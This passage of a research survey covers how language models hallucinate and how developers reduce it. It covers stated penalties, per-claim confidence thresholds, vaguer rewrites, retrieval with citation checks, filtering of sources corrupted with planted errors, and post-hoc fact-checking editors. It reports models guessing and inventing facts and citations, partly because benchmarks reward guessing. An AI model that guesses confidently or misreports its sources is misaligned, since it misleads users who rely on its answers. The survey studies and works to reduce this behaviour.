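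Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, to which Kalai and colleagues add two proposals. The first is to state the scoring rule in the question, because a model cannot adjust to a penalty that it isn't told about. The second is to put such rules into the mainstream tests that developers already compete on. They argue that separate hallucination tests do little while a dozen better-known tests reward guessing.

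In February 2026 they tried this on SimpleQA with four leading models of the time. They compared each model's ordinary answers with its answers under a safeguard in which the model answers twice, checks whether the two answers agree, and declines if they don't. The last two columns below show scores under instructions equivalent to a one-point penalty for errors.

| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Accuracy with safeguard | Score, penalty stated | Score with safeguard |
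|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The safeguard reduced errors in every model but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When scoring included the penalty, the safeguard raised every score. Stating the penalty in the question also changed how the models behaved without the safeguard. GPT-5 scored 0.18 when the question mentioned a one-point penalty and 0.05 when the same penalty was applied but not mentioned.

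However, stating the rule was not enough to stop the models from guessing too much. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by declining every question. The experiment also does not show how much of today's hallucination comes from training towards accuracy scores. Measuring that would require training two models that differ only in how their developers score them.

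### How much models differ in guessing

Models differ widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, measures this with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions with short answers. The firm's "hallucination rate" is the share of guesses among the questions a model did not answer correctly. By the same measure, the SimpleQA results of Kalai and colleagues give rates of about 97% for o4-mini and 25% for GPT-5-mini when the question states no scoring rule.

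These figures leave out the questions that a model gets right, so they are not error rates. Suppose one model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 6 of the other 10, while a second answers 50 correctly and guesses wrongly on 5 of the other 50. Their hallucination rates are 60% and 10%, yet they make almost the same number of errors. The rate measures how often a model guesses wrongly when it lacks the answer. Two models from the same company have rates of 25% and 97%, which suggests that developers have a lot of control over this.

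A model with a low rate on short questions may still often invent details in a biography. A short question asks for one fact, and the model either gives it or declines. In a long answer, the model has already started writing about someone it recognises when it reaches a detail it has not learned.

### Applying the threshold to each claim

Kalai and colleagues mostly discuss single questions. To fit a biography into their theory, they count the whole answer as an error if it contains any falsehood, though they note that it would be natural to count the errors. For long answers, the threshold is more useful when the model applies it to each claim.

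The table below gives invented values for the model's confidence in each of the twelve claims in the biography of Mary I. With *t* = 0.75, stating a claim with confidence *p* earns an average of *p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 3 points.

| Claim | Confidence | Expected points | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her titles, parents, year of birth, accession, death and marriage to Philip (8 claims) | 0.98 each | +0.92 each | State |
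| The wedding was in 1554 | 0.90 | +0.60 | State |
| The wedding was at Winchester Cathedral | 0.70 | −0.20 | Leave out |
| She was born at Windsor Castle | 0.40 | −1.40 | Leave out |
| She gave her gardener a ring | 0.05 | −2.80 | Leave out |

The full biography has an expected score of 3.56 points. Leaving out the last three claims raises it to 7.96, but this removes the true claim about Winchester along with the two bad ones. At *t* = 0.5, where an error loses one point, the Winchester claim would stay. With no penalty for errors, even the claim about the gardener's ring would be worth including.

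A single decision about the whole answer would be much cruder than deciding claim by claim. If the claims are independent, the chance that all twelve are right is about 1%, so a model with a threshold of 0.75 should refuse to write about Mary at all. The nine claims kept under the claim-by-claim rule have a 77% chance of all being right.

*Only Say What You Know* derives the same kind of rule for choosing which steps of a model's reasoning to use. If a correct step gains *u*<sub>1</sub> points and an incorrect one loses *u*<sub>2</sub>, the model should use a step when its probability of being correct is at least *u*<sub>2</sub>/(*u*<sub>1</sub> + *u*<sub>2</sub>). With values of 1 and 3, this is again 0.75. The paper also shows that if the estimated probability is never off by more than ε, errors in the estimate lower the expected score by at most (*u*<sub>1</sub> + *u*<sub>2</sub>)ε per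 step. With the same values, an estimate that could be wrong by 0.1 would reduce the expected score by no more than 0.4 points per step.

No single confidence threshold suits every claim, because some errors do more harm than others. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the capacity of an elevator is more harmful than inventing the meaning of an acronym. A careful writer would want to be surer of the elevator's capacity, even if both claims appeared in the same paragraph.

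### Replacing a detail with a vaguer one

Leaving out a claim discards everything in it, including the parts the model is sure about. The model in the example might doubt that Mary was born at Windsor Castle but be confident that she was born in a royal palace near London, which is true. Kalai and colleagues similarly argue that "sometime in autumn" can be a better answer than a specific day the model has guessed.

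Goren and colleagues developed this idea into a method called Selective Abstraction. The model first writes its answer as usual, splits it into claims, and gives each claim a confidence score with the whole list in view. For every claim that scores below a chosen threshold, the model writes a series of increasingly vague versions, ending with an empty one, and scores those too. For Mary's birthplace, the series might run from "at Windsor Castle" to "in a royal palace near London" to "in England". The method selects the most specific version that passes the threshold, and the model combines the selected versions into a new text.

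To evaluate it, the researchers needed to measure how much information survives. They treat a claim as more informative if it is true of fewer things. For a claim about a person, let *N* be the number of people in a reference set and *N<sub>c</sub>* the number who fit the description. The information in the claim is then

$$I(c) = 1 - \frac{\log N_c}{\log N}$$

Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia, lists about 12.35 million people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore scores 0.39 and "born in England" scores 0.28. Replacing "London" with "England" keeps about 70% of the information, while deleting the claim keeps none. The measure doesn't account for which information a reader wants, so a vaguer claim can keep most of the score but lose the one detail that mattered.

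Goren and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 and four open models on 183 biographies and 76 LongFact questions. An automatic checker searched Wikipedia for evidence about each claim. For each method, they plotted the share of unsupported claims against the share of information kept at every threshold, then measured the area under the curve. A smaller area means fewer unsupported claims for the same amount of information. Compared with deleting uncertain claims, Selective Abstraction reduced this area by an average of 21% for biographies and 13% for LongFact. GPT-5.2 had the largest reduction on biographies, 36%.

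Some of the benefit comes from making claims vaguer, and some from the ordered series. Selective Abstraction reduced the area by only 7% and 8% compared with letting the model rewrite each uncertain claim freely, without a series to choose from. Asking the model to match its level of detail to its confidence while writing the first draft worked less well. For the same amount of information, the share of unsupported claims in those answers was 12 percentage points higher on biographies and 10 points higher on LongFact.

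In one answer about the 1967 Marburg virus outbreak, 26% of the claims made by gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, were unsupported. Setting the threshold at 90 out of 100 lowered that share to 14% and kept 83% of the information.

Editing claim by claim could also leave a sentence referring to something that is no longer there. Goren and colleagues checked for this by hand in ten biographies with 619 claims. They found 114 cases where one claim depended on another for its meaning, and only four of these became unclear at some threshold. The final rewriting step was also fairly faithful. GPT-5.6 Sol, used as a judge, rated about 96% of the selected versions as intact in the new text and only 0.2% as distorted.

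### Recalling freely and answering cautiously

Selective Abstraction edits a finished answer and needs several extra calls to the model. Calibration-aware generation, the method in *Only Say What You Know*, instead trains a model to select its content before it answers. Many current models write out their reasoning first, and anything they recall there, reliable or not, can end up in the answer. The trained model still recalls freely, but it labels each reasoning step as reliable or unreliable and draws on the reliable steps for its answer.

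The training data came from 5,000 questions in ELI5, a collection of requests for explanations posted on Reddit. For each question, the researchers had a model reason and write an answer. They used VeriScore to measure the share of claims in each reasoning step that web search results supported, and labelled the step reliable if that share reached a set level. GPT-5 then rewrote the answer using only facts from reliable steps. In a sample of 1,000 answers, rewriting raised the average factuality score from 67.8% to 79.8%, and 96% of the rewritten answers contained only information from the original reasoning or answer.

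The researchers fine-tuned models on the labelled reasoning and the rewritten answers. The trained models write the labels themselves, without a search engine. In a second stage, smaller models answered 3,000 more questions and learned to match the word-by-word probabilities of a larger model that already used the method.

The researchers tested five Qwen3 and Llama models on five sets of long-form questions. The table gives the average VeriScore on four of those sets. Like F<sub>1</sub>@*K*, VeriScore combines precision with a capped count of supported claims. The table also includes a method that teaches models to decline whole questions.

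| Model | Original | Declining whole questions | Calibration-aware, first stage | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 37.9 | 63.2 | 66.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 30.2 | 69.1 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 44.2 | 73.1 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 24.2 | 71.8 | – |

Declining to answer whole questions gave poor results because it discarded many claims that the models could have got right. Calibration-aware generation improved every model, mainly by raising precision. For Qwen3-8B, the first stage raised the share of supported claims from 60% to 71%, leaving 29% unsupported.

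Two further experiments suggest that the labels guide the answer. Without the labels, Qwen3-14B's score on biographies fell from 54.7 to 48.1. Flipping some labels at random also changed the length of answers, which became longer when unreliable steps were marked as reliable and shorter when reliable steps were marked as unreliable.

After training, the answers of the three Qwen3 models also became 56% to 63% shorter, while their reasoning shrank by only 3% to 13%. *Only Say What You Know* reports a moderate loss of helpfulness, but its measure probably understates the loss for readers who want detail. Recall stops rising once an answer has *K* supported claims, so a model can drop any beyond that number without lowering its recall.

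### Giving each statement a confidence score

A model can also keep an uncertain claim and mark how uncertain it is. In *LoVeC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models to add a numerical confidence score to each statement as they write. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, each answer gets a numerical reward, and behaviour that earns high rewards becomes more likely.

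A suitable reward can make stating confidence honestly the best strategy. A standard choice penalises the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 if the statement is right and 0 if it is wrong. If a statement has a 70% chance of being right, the average penalty is lowest, at 0.21, when the stated confidence is 0.7. Claiming certainty raises it to 0.30.

On three sets of long-form questions, the models Zhang and colleagues trained with LoVeC gave better-calibrated confidence scores than the other methods, and the improvement carried over to new subjects. LoVeC was also 20 times faster than the usual alternative of having the model answer the same question many times and checking which statements recur, because the model produces its scores along with the answer.

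Scores let each reader choose a threshold. Someone with a passing interest in Mary I might accept a 70% chance that she married at Winchester, while a historian would look it up. Software could also use the scores to decide which claims to remove or make vaguer, since Selective Abstraction works with any measure of confidence.

A false claim is still false when it comes with a confidence score. Kalai and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a model invents every answer and gives each one 0% confidence. The model would be perfectly calibrated but useless. They argue that withholding such answers may be better in many applications, especially for people who ignore warnings. Stated probabilities can also sound absurd in ordinary prose, as in their example of a chatbot that is "1/365 certain" of somebody's birthday.

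### Whether cautious answers are less useful

The most obvious objection to this view is that a vague answer can be true but useless. Selective Abstraction sometimes produces such answers at high thresholds. An answer about the Ice Bucket Challenge, a 2014 fundraising campaign in which celebrities poured cold water over their heads, ended up with the statement "Oprah participated in an event". A forecast of social media in 2035 was reduced to one sentence about users meeting online and interacting with software.

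Goren and colleagues reply that the threshold is adjustable and that readers often prefer the more cautious text. They had GPT-5.6 Sol compare 100 original answers with their edited versions and judge which would be more useful to the person asking. The model could search the web and was not told which version was which. It chose the edited version in 58 pairs and the original in 21, and rated the rest as ties. A human annotator judged 30 of the pairs and agreed with the model's majority verdict on 25.

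The overall figure combines very different results for different models. For gpt-oss-120b, the judge preferred the edited answer in 18 of 20 pairs and never preferred the original. For GPT-5.2, the strongest model in the study, it preferred the edited answer in only 3 of 20 pairs and the original in 12. In many of those 12, the two versions were about equally correct, and the original had more detail or better organisation.

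Twenty pairs is a small sample, but the pattern makes sense. GPT-5.2 had by far the fewest unsupported claims on biographies, so the method had less to fix and was more likely to remove something true when it made claims vaguer. If this holds generally, making claims vaguer across the board will become less attractive as models improve, and a cautious model will need to identify its few bad claims more precisely. The case for caution is stronger where one error does serious damage, as with the elevator's capacity.

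### Whether the model's confidence can be trusted

Picking out the bad claims depends on confidence scores that are often much too high. In one of Goren and colleagues' tests, 81% of the claims in gpt-oss-120b's answers were unsupported. When the researchers required a stated confidence above 80 out of 100, 64% of the claims in the new answers were still unsupported. If the scores had been accurate, the figure would have been below 20%. Chauhan found that models also tend to repeat popular misconceptions with steady confidence, so a threshold would let many of them through.

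One reply is that a useful score only has to rank claims in roughly the right order, because the threshold can make up for inflated scores. Goren and colleagues choose the threshold using answers that a checker has already marked. For each claim in these answers, they find the lowest threshold at which Selective Abstraction would produce a supported version. They then sort these thresholds and choose one high enough for all but a target share of the claims. With 999 claims and a target of 10% unsupported, they would choose the 900th lowest.

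In repeated trials, the share of unsupported claims in new answers averaged close to the target, with some variation. The guarantee depends on the new claims resembling the old ones. When the researchers set the threshold on LongFact questions and applied it to biographies, the trade-off was less favourable, though the result stayed broadly in line with the target. A developer would therefore need checked answers from the subjects people ask about. Even then, the guarantee covers the average over many claims, not any particular one.

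The other reply is to improve the scores, as LoVeC and calibration-aware generation try to do. How much the scores can improve depends on whether a model's internal activations carry information about which of its claims are false.

Even perfect confidence scores could not supply a fact the model never learned. In the biography experiments in *Only Say What You Know*, the first stage of calibration-aware training raised Qwen3-8B's score from 39.9 to 49.7. Giving the original model relevant documents, which can supply missing facts, raised it to 84.4, and doing both raised it to 86.5.

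## The view that every claim should rest on retrieved evidence

Retrieval means fetching documents, often by web search, for the model to use while it answers. The main argument for it is that a document can supply the right birthplace, for example, while caution can only remove a wrong one from the answer.

Supporters of retrieval think that models should not rely on memory for rare facts. Kalai and Vempala argue that a calibrated model must often be wrong about arbitrary facts that appear only once in its training data. A search engine can find such a fact even if it appears on only one page. Retrieval can also supply newer information, so a model whose training data ends before the Paris Olympics can still name the latest host city by reading a newer page. Readers can also check a cited page. Someone who doubts that Mary I married at Winchester can open the source, but if the model only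 states 70% confidence, they have to do their own research.

A typical system turns the request into one or more search queries, retrieves passages and adds them to the model's input. If a passage says that Mary was born at Greenwich, the token for Greenwich becomes much more likely, but not certain. The model can still draw on unreliable associations from its training, misinterpret the passage, or copy a mistake from it.

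### Whether answers depend on the documents

Early systems made little use of what they retrieved. In *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021) built a system that led the public ranking for ELI5, the collection of Reddit questions. When they replaced the retrieved documents with randomly chosen ones, the answers scored almost the same. The system could do well from memory partly because at least 81% of the validation questions also appeared, in different words, in the training set.

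Later work made citations part of the task. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-3 to search the web, open pages and collect quotations to support its answer, so that human raters could judge its accuracy more easily. In 56% of comparisons, the raters preferred its answers to those of the people who had demonstrated the task. In *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) introduced ALCE, a benchmark that checks citations automatically. On the ELI5 questions, even the best models they tested failed to fully support their statements about half the time.

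ALCE scores citations with two measures. Citation recall is the share of statements that their cited sources, taken together, fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that help support their statements. A citation fails if the sources cited for its statement do not together support that statement, or if its source is not sufficient alone and the other sources are sufficient without it.

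Suppose an answer consists of these two sentences, with the sources in parentheses:

> Mary I was the daughter of Henry VIII and Catherine of Aragon (succession page). She married Philip of Spain at Winchester Cathedral in 1554 (succession page, cathedral guide).

The succession page lists Mary's parents but doesn't mention her wedding, and the guide describes the wedding in full. The cited sources fully support both sentences, so recall is 100%. Two of the three citations are useful, so precision is 67%. The scores depend on which sources the answer cites for the wedding.

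| Sources given for the wedding | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|
| Succession page and cathedral guide | 2/2 = 100% | 2/3 = 67% |
| Cathedral guide only | 2/2 = 100% | 2/2 = 100% |
| Succession page only | 1/2 = 50% | 1/2 = 50% |
| None | 1/2 = 50% | 1/1 = 100% |

As with factual precision, a model can get perfect citation precision by citing very little. Citation recall also differs from coverage, because it depends only on what the answer says, not on what the answer leaves out.

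Neither measure shows where the model got a statement. The model could write both sentences from memory and then attach pages that happen to agree. That makes no difference to a reader who wants to check the wedding, but it matters to a developer who expects the answer to change when the documents change. Swapping the documents, as Krishna and colleagues did, directly tests whether the answer depends on them.

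### How HalluHard checks citations

HalluHard, a benchmark that Fan and colleagues published in February 2026, tests citations on difficult material. The model must cite a source inline for each factual claim in conversations about law, research papers and medical guidelines, but not in those about programming. A second language model plays the user and writes the follow-up questions.

To limit the cost, the researchers used 100 opening questions from each of the three subjects with citations and drew five claims at random from each answer. That gave up to 1,500 claims per subject for each model. Because the number of claims drawn from each answer is fixed, a model gains little by writing less.

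The checking begins with a language model that extracts each claim together with its source. It skips sources that the answer merely lists, and it skips expressions of uncertainty. The judge, another language model, then finds and reads the source, looking for two kinds of failure:

- A reference failure means that the source does not exist or that the answer misdescribes it. The rules are strict. A real court case with the wrong year or page number fails.
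- A content failure means that the source does not fully support the claim. If a claim has several parts and the source confirms all but one, the claim still fails.

A claim does not count as hallucinated if it comes with a caveat that the model would need to check it, or if the judge can't open the source because the website blocks access. The second rule probably makes the measured rates a little too low, while the strict matching of references raises them. The rates also don't directly measure truth, since a correct statement of medical advice that cites the wrong guideline counts as a hallucination.

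For programming, the judge assesses the whole answer rather than each claim, because a function that looks invented may be defined elsewhere in the answer. It marks the answer as hallucinated if any installation step, import or function call is false. HalluHard's overall average therefore combines three per-claim rates with one per-answer rate.

### Invented sources and misreported ones

Fan and colleagues tested two models released in late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-thinking (the reasoning version of GPT-5.2), with and without web search. The table shows their hallucination rates.

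| Subject | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research questions | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search helped most with research papers and medical guidelines, where models without it were wrong about most of what they cited. With search, GPT-5.2-thinking did slightly worse on legal cases and Opus 4.5 did slightly worse on programming, but both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

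For research questions, the researchers also reported the two kinds of failure separately. Almost every claim with a reference failure also had a content failure. If a claim counts as hallucinated when it fails either test, subtracting the reference failures from the total number of hallucinated claims leaves those that cite a real source correctly but misreport its content. The last row below is based on this difference and shows how often a correctly cited source failed to support the claim.

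| Research questions | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference failures | 38.6% | 7.0% | 28.1% | 6.4% |
| Content failures | 83.9% | 29.5% | 73.8% | 51.6% |
| Unsupported, among claims with a correctly cited source | 74% | 24% | 66% | 49% |

Search largely stopped both models from inventing references, but it did much less to make GPT-5.2-thinking report its sources correctly. About half of the claims for which this model cited a real paper or page still went beyond the source's content.

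Fan and colleagues suggest that the two failures differ because of what is available online. A paper's title appears on many web pages, while the details of its method or results may appear only in the full text, which is often a PDF. The models could not open PDFs directly from their search results, so a model may find a paper's title and summary, then fill in the details.

GPT more often retrieved research papers, while Claude cited many more encyclopedia pages. Encyclopedia pages are easier to open and to summarise correctly, which may partly explain Claude's lower rate of content failures. A specialist might still prefer the original paper, even though a model is more likely to misreport it.

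The errors that remain after a search are also harder for readers to notice. Without search, 37% of GPT-5.2-thinking's hallucinated claims on research questions had a reference failure, which a reader could discover by looking up the source. With search, the share fell to 12%. For Opus 4.5, it fell from 46% to 24%. A citation lets readers check a claim, but they may have to read the paper to do so. A person who only clicks on the link and sees a real paper on the right subject would miss most of the errors.

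### Model size, reasoning and repeated errors

More capable models hallucinated less. Without search, the average hallucination rate was 85.1% for GPT-5-nano, 75.9% for GPT-5-mini, 71.8% for the full GPT-5 and 58.8% for GPT-5.2. Among Claude models, it was 79.5% for Haiku 4.5 and 60.0% for Opus 4.5.

Reasoning before answering helped some models, but more reasoning did not reliably help further. On legal cases, GPT-5.2 had a hallucination rate of 46.4% without reasoning, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Opus 4.5's rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting. DeepSeek's reasoning and non-reasoning modes averaged 76.8% and 75.8%. Models that reason longer also tend to write more detailed answers. Opus 4.5 cited 734 different legal sources at low effort and 1,073 at high, so its nearly constant rate meant more unsupported claims in total.

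Random choice between likely tokens was not an important cause. Opus 4.5 averaged 60.0% at a setting that almost always picks the most likely token and 59.6% at one that allows more variety.

In the three subjects with citations, hallucination rates rose as the conversation went on. The model processes its own earlier answers along with each new question, and Fan and colleagues think it builds on its earlier mistakes. They counted how many of the wrong references in the first answer to a research question reappeared later. GPT-5.2 repeated 34 of 166 (about 20%), and Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256 (about 4%). Since most of the wrong references did not reappear, copying them can explain only part of the rise. Follow-up questions may also have asked for details that are harder to find.

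Programming showed the opposite pattern. Those conversations usually began with a request to build something and then narrowed to fixing one function or handling one special case, which left less room for made-up content.

### Obscure facts and invented ones

High hallucination rates on obscure subjects could mean that models make things up whenever they lack information. Fan and colleagues tested this in a separate experiment with 350 short-answer questions. Some asked about real but little-known things, such as the dimensions of *Surface 6*, a painting by Abir Karmakar, or the identifying number of a paper with six citations. Others used the same wording to ask about artworks and papers that do not exist.

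The models were more likely to hallucinate about obscure real items than about invented ones, which they more often declined to answer questions about. Fan and colleagues suspect that an invented title leaves no consistent trace in the training data, while an obscure real one often leaves a faint one. A faint trace gives the model some chance of guessing correctly, and its training has rewarded guessing. Similarly, Claude 3.5 Haiku recognised Andrej Karpathy's name and attributed someone else's paper to him.

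Results by programming language fit the same explanation. Every model but one did best in Python, an extremely common language, or did equally well in Python and R. DeepSeek-Chat's hallucination rate was 48.7% in Python and 82.7% in Elixir, a much less popular language.

The experiment suggests a problem for retrieval systems that let the model decide when to search. If a model is most likely to hallucinate about subjects on which it has only partial information, it may skip the search in those cases. Searching for every factual claim would avoid this but would cost more. GPT-5.2-thinking declined more of the obscure questions than GPT-5.2 did, so reasoning may help some models identify questions they can't answer reliably.

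### Writing only from a given list of claims

HalluHard's content failures could come from poor searching, unreadable files or careless writing. He, Yen and colleagues (2025) tested the writing step alone in *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation*. They gave models a list of short, self-contained claims and asked them to write a text that made no other claims. In one version of the task, the text had to include every claim on the list, and in the other, the model had to choose the relevant ones.

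Suppose the list gives Mary I's birth year as 1516, her father as Henry VIII and the year she became queen as 1553. A model that writes "Mary was born at Greenwich in 1516" has broken the rule. Greenwich is correct, but it came from the model's memory, and relying on memory would on another occasion produce a wrong birthplace, such as Windsor. The test therefore counts every addition as an error, even if it is true.

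Strong models did surprisingly poorly at this. He and colleagues tested them on eight kinds of writing, including summaries and biographies, and more than 70% of the texts contained something the list did not support. A single addition was enough for a text to fail, so most of the content may still have been supported. But even an occasional addition defeats the purpose if the reader expects every statement to have a source.

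The researchers trained a model with eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns) to prefer texts that kept to the list. This raised its score from 69.1% to 91.0% on the version of the task that requires the text to include every claim on the list. The score combines the share of the text's claims that the list supports with the share of the list that the text includes.

In this approach, one part of a system finds and verifies claims, and another turns them into prose. It suits biographies and summaries better than answers that require the model to select or reason. In *KITAB* (2023), a test that asks for books meeting stated conditions, models were no better at satisfying the conditions even when given an author's complete book list.

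### When the sources are wrong

A model that follows its sources faithfully will also repeat their errors. Eletter, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured this damage in *MIRAGE* and proposed a defence. They collected web passages for questions from four sets, including LongFact and the biographies from FActScore, and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each passage to include at least one error. The rewritten passages stayed fluent and on topic. Some changed a single fact, such as a year. Others left out an important qualification, added an invented committee or study, or reversed a statement, for example from "was not convicted" to "was convicted".

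Each model then received 20 passages per question. In one condition half of the passages contained planted errors, and in another all did. The table shows GPT-4o-mini's average scores on VeriScore's combined measure of precision and recall.

| Passages given to the model | Ordinary retrieval | With MIRAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Half with planted errors | 53.9 | 83.4 |
| All with planted errors | 39.9 | 78.0 |

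The model scored 75.9 without any passages, so ordinary retrieval was much worse than no retrieval, even when half of the passages were sound. The model could state many of the facts correctly without retrieval but stopped doing so when a passage contradicted them.

MIRAGE compares the passages with one another before the model writes anything. It relies on the idea that independent sources tend to agree about what is true, while false statements conflict with the true ones and with each other. The method treats each sentence as a claim and looks for pairs of sentences from different passages that share many words. A small language model estimates the probability that one sentence implies the other, $p_e$, and the probability that it contradicts it, $p_c$. Each pair gets a support weight and a contradiction weight:

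$$w^{+} = \max(0,\; 2p_e - 1), \qquad w^{-} = p_c$$

The system also searches for evidence against the highest-ranked claims and penalises any that this evidence contradicts.

Next, each claim *c* gets a score of its own,

$$s(c) = \log(1 + n) + \alpha \cdot \text{trust} + \beta \cdot r$$

where *n* is the number of other claims that support it, *trust* is a rough rating of the website, and *r* measures how well the passage matched the question. The constants α and β set the importance of the last two terms. MIRAGE then looks for a set of claims *S* with a high total,

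$$F(S) = \sum_{c \in S} s(c) + \sum_{i,j \in S} \left(w^{+}_{ij} - w^{-}_{ij}\right)$$

It starts with all the claims and keeps removing one as long as this raises the total.

Suppose three passages give Mary's birthplace as Greenwich and one gives it as Windsor. Each pair of Greenwich claims has a support weight of 0.9, and each Greenwich claim contradicts the Windsor claim with a weight of 0.9. Leaving out the trust and relevance terms, each Greenwich claim scores log 3, or about 1.1, and the Windsor claim scores 0. With all four claims included, the three supports cancel the three contradictions, so the total is 3.3. Removing the Windsor claim raises the total to 6.0, so MIRAGE drops it.

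Before using the surviving claims, the system checks that few of them still contradict each other and that they come from enough different websites. If they pass, the model receives the list of claims with instructions to base its answer on them. If they fail, the system discards all the evidence and lets the model answer from memory.

This explains the results in the table. When half of the passages were sound, MIRAGE kept enough good evidence to beat the model's memory by more than seven points. When every passage contained an error, it blocked retrieval for nearly all questions and scored about as well as the model did from memory. Falling back on memory therefore offers little protection when the model never learned the fact. On LongFact with every passage corrupted, Eletter and colleagues report 88.9 for GPT-4o-mini with MIRAGE, compared with 74.9 for the best competing defence. With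 clean passages, MIRAGE did about as well as ordinary retrieval.

The formula can miss invented details that nothing contradicts. A sentence about Mary giving her gardener a ring would have neither support nor contradictions. Unless the website's trust rating is negative, the sentence's score cannot fall below zero, so removing it would not raise the total. MIRAGE would keep it as long as the rest of the evidence passed the final check. A misleading passage that omits a qualification could survive for the same reason. MIRAGE also works with whole sentences, so when it drops a sentence with one false detail, it loses the true details too.

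The planted errors were probably easier to detect than many real ones. GPT-4o-mini corrupted each passage separately, so two passages about the same event would often contain different errors. Websites, however, copy from each other. If three sites listed Windsor as Mary's birthplace and only one listed Greenwich, the same calculation would keep Windsor and remove Greenwich, the correct answer.

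## The view that a draft should be checked and corrected claim by claim

Some researchers think developers should treat language models the way publishers treat authors. Publishers expect some errors, so they employ fact-checkers to question the statements in a finished draft one at a time. Caution and retrieval both reduce a model's unsupported claims, but neither eliminates them, so these researchers consider checking the finished draft the dependable step.

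Checking a draft after it is written has some practical advantages. Once the draft names a birthplace for Mary I, the checker can search for where she was born, whereas searching before writing requires guessing which facts the answer will need. The checker can work on text from any model without retraining that model. It can also catch mistakes that the model would recognise if shown them separately, as GPT-4 usually did in the snowballing experiments.

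### Searching for evidence, then editing

*RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) described an early system of this kind, which used Google's language model PaLM for most steps. PaLM read the draft and wrote questions about everything that might need evidence. For each question, the system ran a Google search, split the top five pages into four-sentence passages, and kept the most relevant one. PaLM then decided whether the draft and the passage gave the same answer to the question. If the answers differed, PaLM identified the conflicting words in the draft and rewrote them, changing as little as possible.

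The system rejected any edit that changed more than 50 characters or more than half of the text. It repeated the comparison for every question, then attached up to five passages as evidence. In the biography of Mary, if a passage named Greenwich, the system would replace "Windsor Castle" and leave the rest of the sentence unchanged.

Gao and colleagues scored the results on two measures. Attribution is the share of sentences that human raters judged to be fully supported by the attached evidence. Preservation is zero if the edit changes the intent of the passage, and otherwise falls as the edit changes more characters. Attribution alone would be easy to game, since an editor could replace the draft with a copy of any web page and cite that page.

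The researchers compared RARR with two other systems on PaLM's answers to factual questions. EFEC is an editor trained on Wikipedia passages, and LaMDA is a Google dialogue model that revises its replies after a search. The starting scores differ because LaMDA found its own evidence.

| Editor | Attribution before | Attribution after | Preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EFEC | 35.4% | 48.3% | 10.4% |
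| LaMDA | 18.3% | 30.4% | 21.1% |
| RARR | 35.4% | 43.4% | 83.1% |

EFEC reached the highest attribution partly by cutting whole passages down to one sentence, which is easier to support than several. RARR kept most of the text but raised attribution by only eight points, and more than half of the sentences still lacked full support. Better editing was possible, since 30 passages that the researchers edited by hand until the evidence supported everything still scored 88% for preservation.

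The gain is small partly because RARR tends to keep claims for which it finds no evidence. It edits only when a passage disagrees with the draft, so it would probably leave in the claim about the gardener's ring. Checking for disagreement helps prevent wrong edits. In a test without this check, RARR changed a correct-looking statement that starfish arrived on ocean currents to say that they arrived in ships' ballast water, because it had found a page about ballast water.

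Some of RARR's edits made the text worse. One draft correctly said that the series *In the Heat of the Night* aired on NBC, and RARR changed this to MeTV after finding a page that advertised reruns. Another draft said that Homer Simpson can count to five on one hand because he has five fingers. RARR corrected the number of fingers to four but left the conclusion unchanged.

A checker that searches using a claim's own wording is also likely to find pages that agree with it. One draft said that California produces more peaches than Georgia or anywhere else. A search using that sentence found an article that repeated the claim. A neutral search for which state produces the most peaches found a newer article that named South Carolina.

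RARR remains a point of comparison for newer systems, including the one in *Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate* (2025).

### Answering questions without sight of the draft

Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, left out the search engine and had the model check itself in four steps:

1. The model drafts an answer.
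2. It reads the draft and writes questions that would test the draft's claims.
3. It answers those questions.
4. It rewrites the draft, using the answers to correct it.

In one example, ChatGPT listed Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York. When asked separately where she was born, it answered Chicago, and it left her out of the final list.

The third step works best if the draft is left out of the model's prompt. If the prompt includes a draft that wrongly gives Windsor as Mary's birthplace, the model is more likely to copy "Windsor" when asked where she was born, and so confirm its mistake.

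Dhuliawala and colleagues tested this with biographies by Llama 65B, a Meta model from 2023. In the joint version, the model wrote the questions and answers in one pass with the draft in its prompt. In the factored version, it answered each question in a separate prompt containing only that question. A third version added a step in which the model compared each answer with the draft and noted any conflict. The last two columns below are rough estimates, calculated by multiplying the average precision by the average number of claims.

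| Version | Factual precision | Claims per biography | Supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 55.9% | 16.6 | 9.3 | 7.3 |
| Joint | 60.8% | 12.8 | 7.8 | 5.0 |
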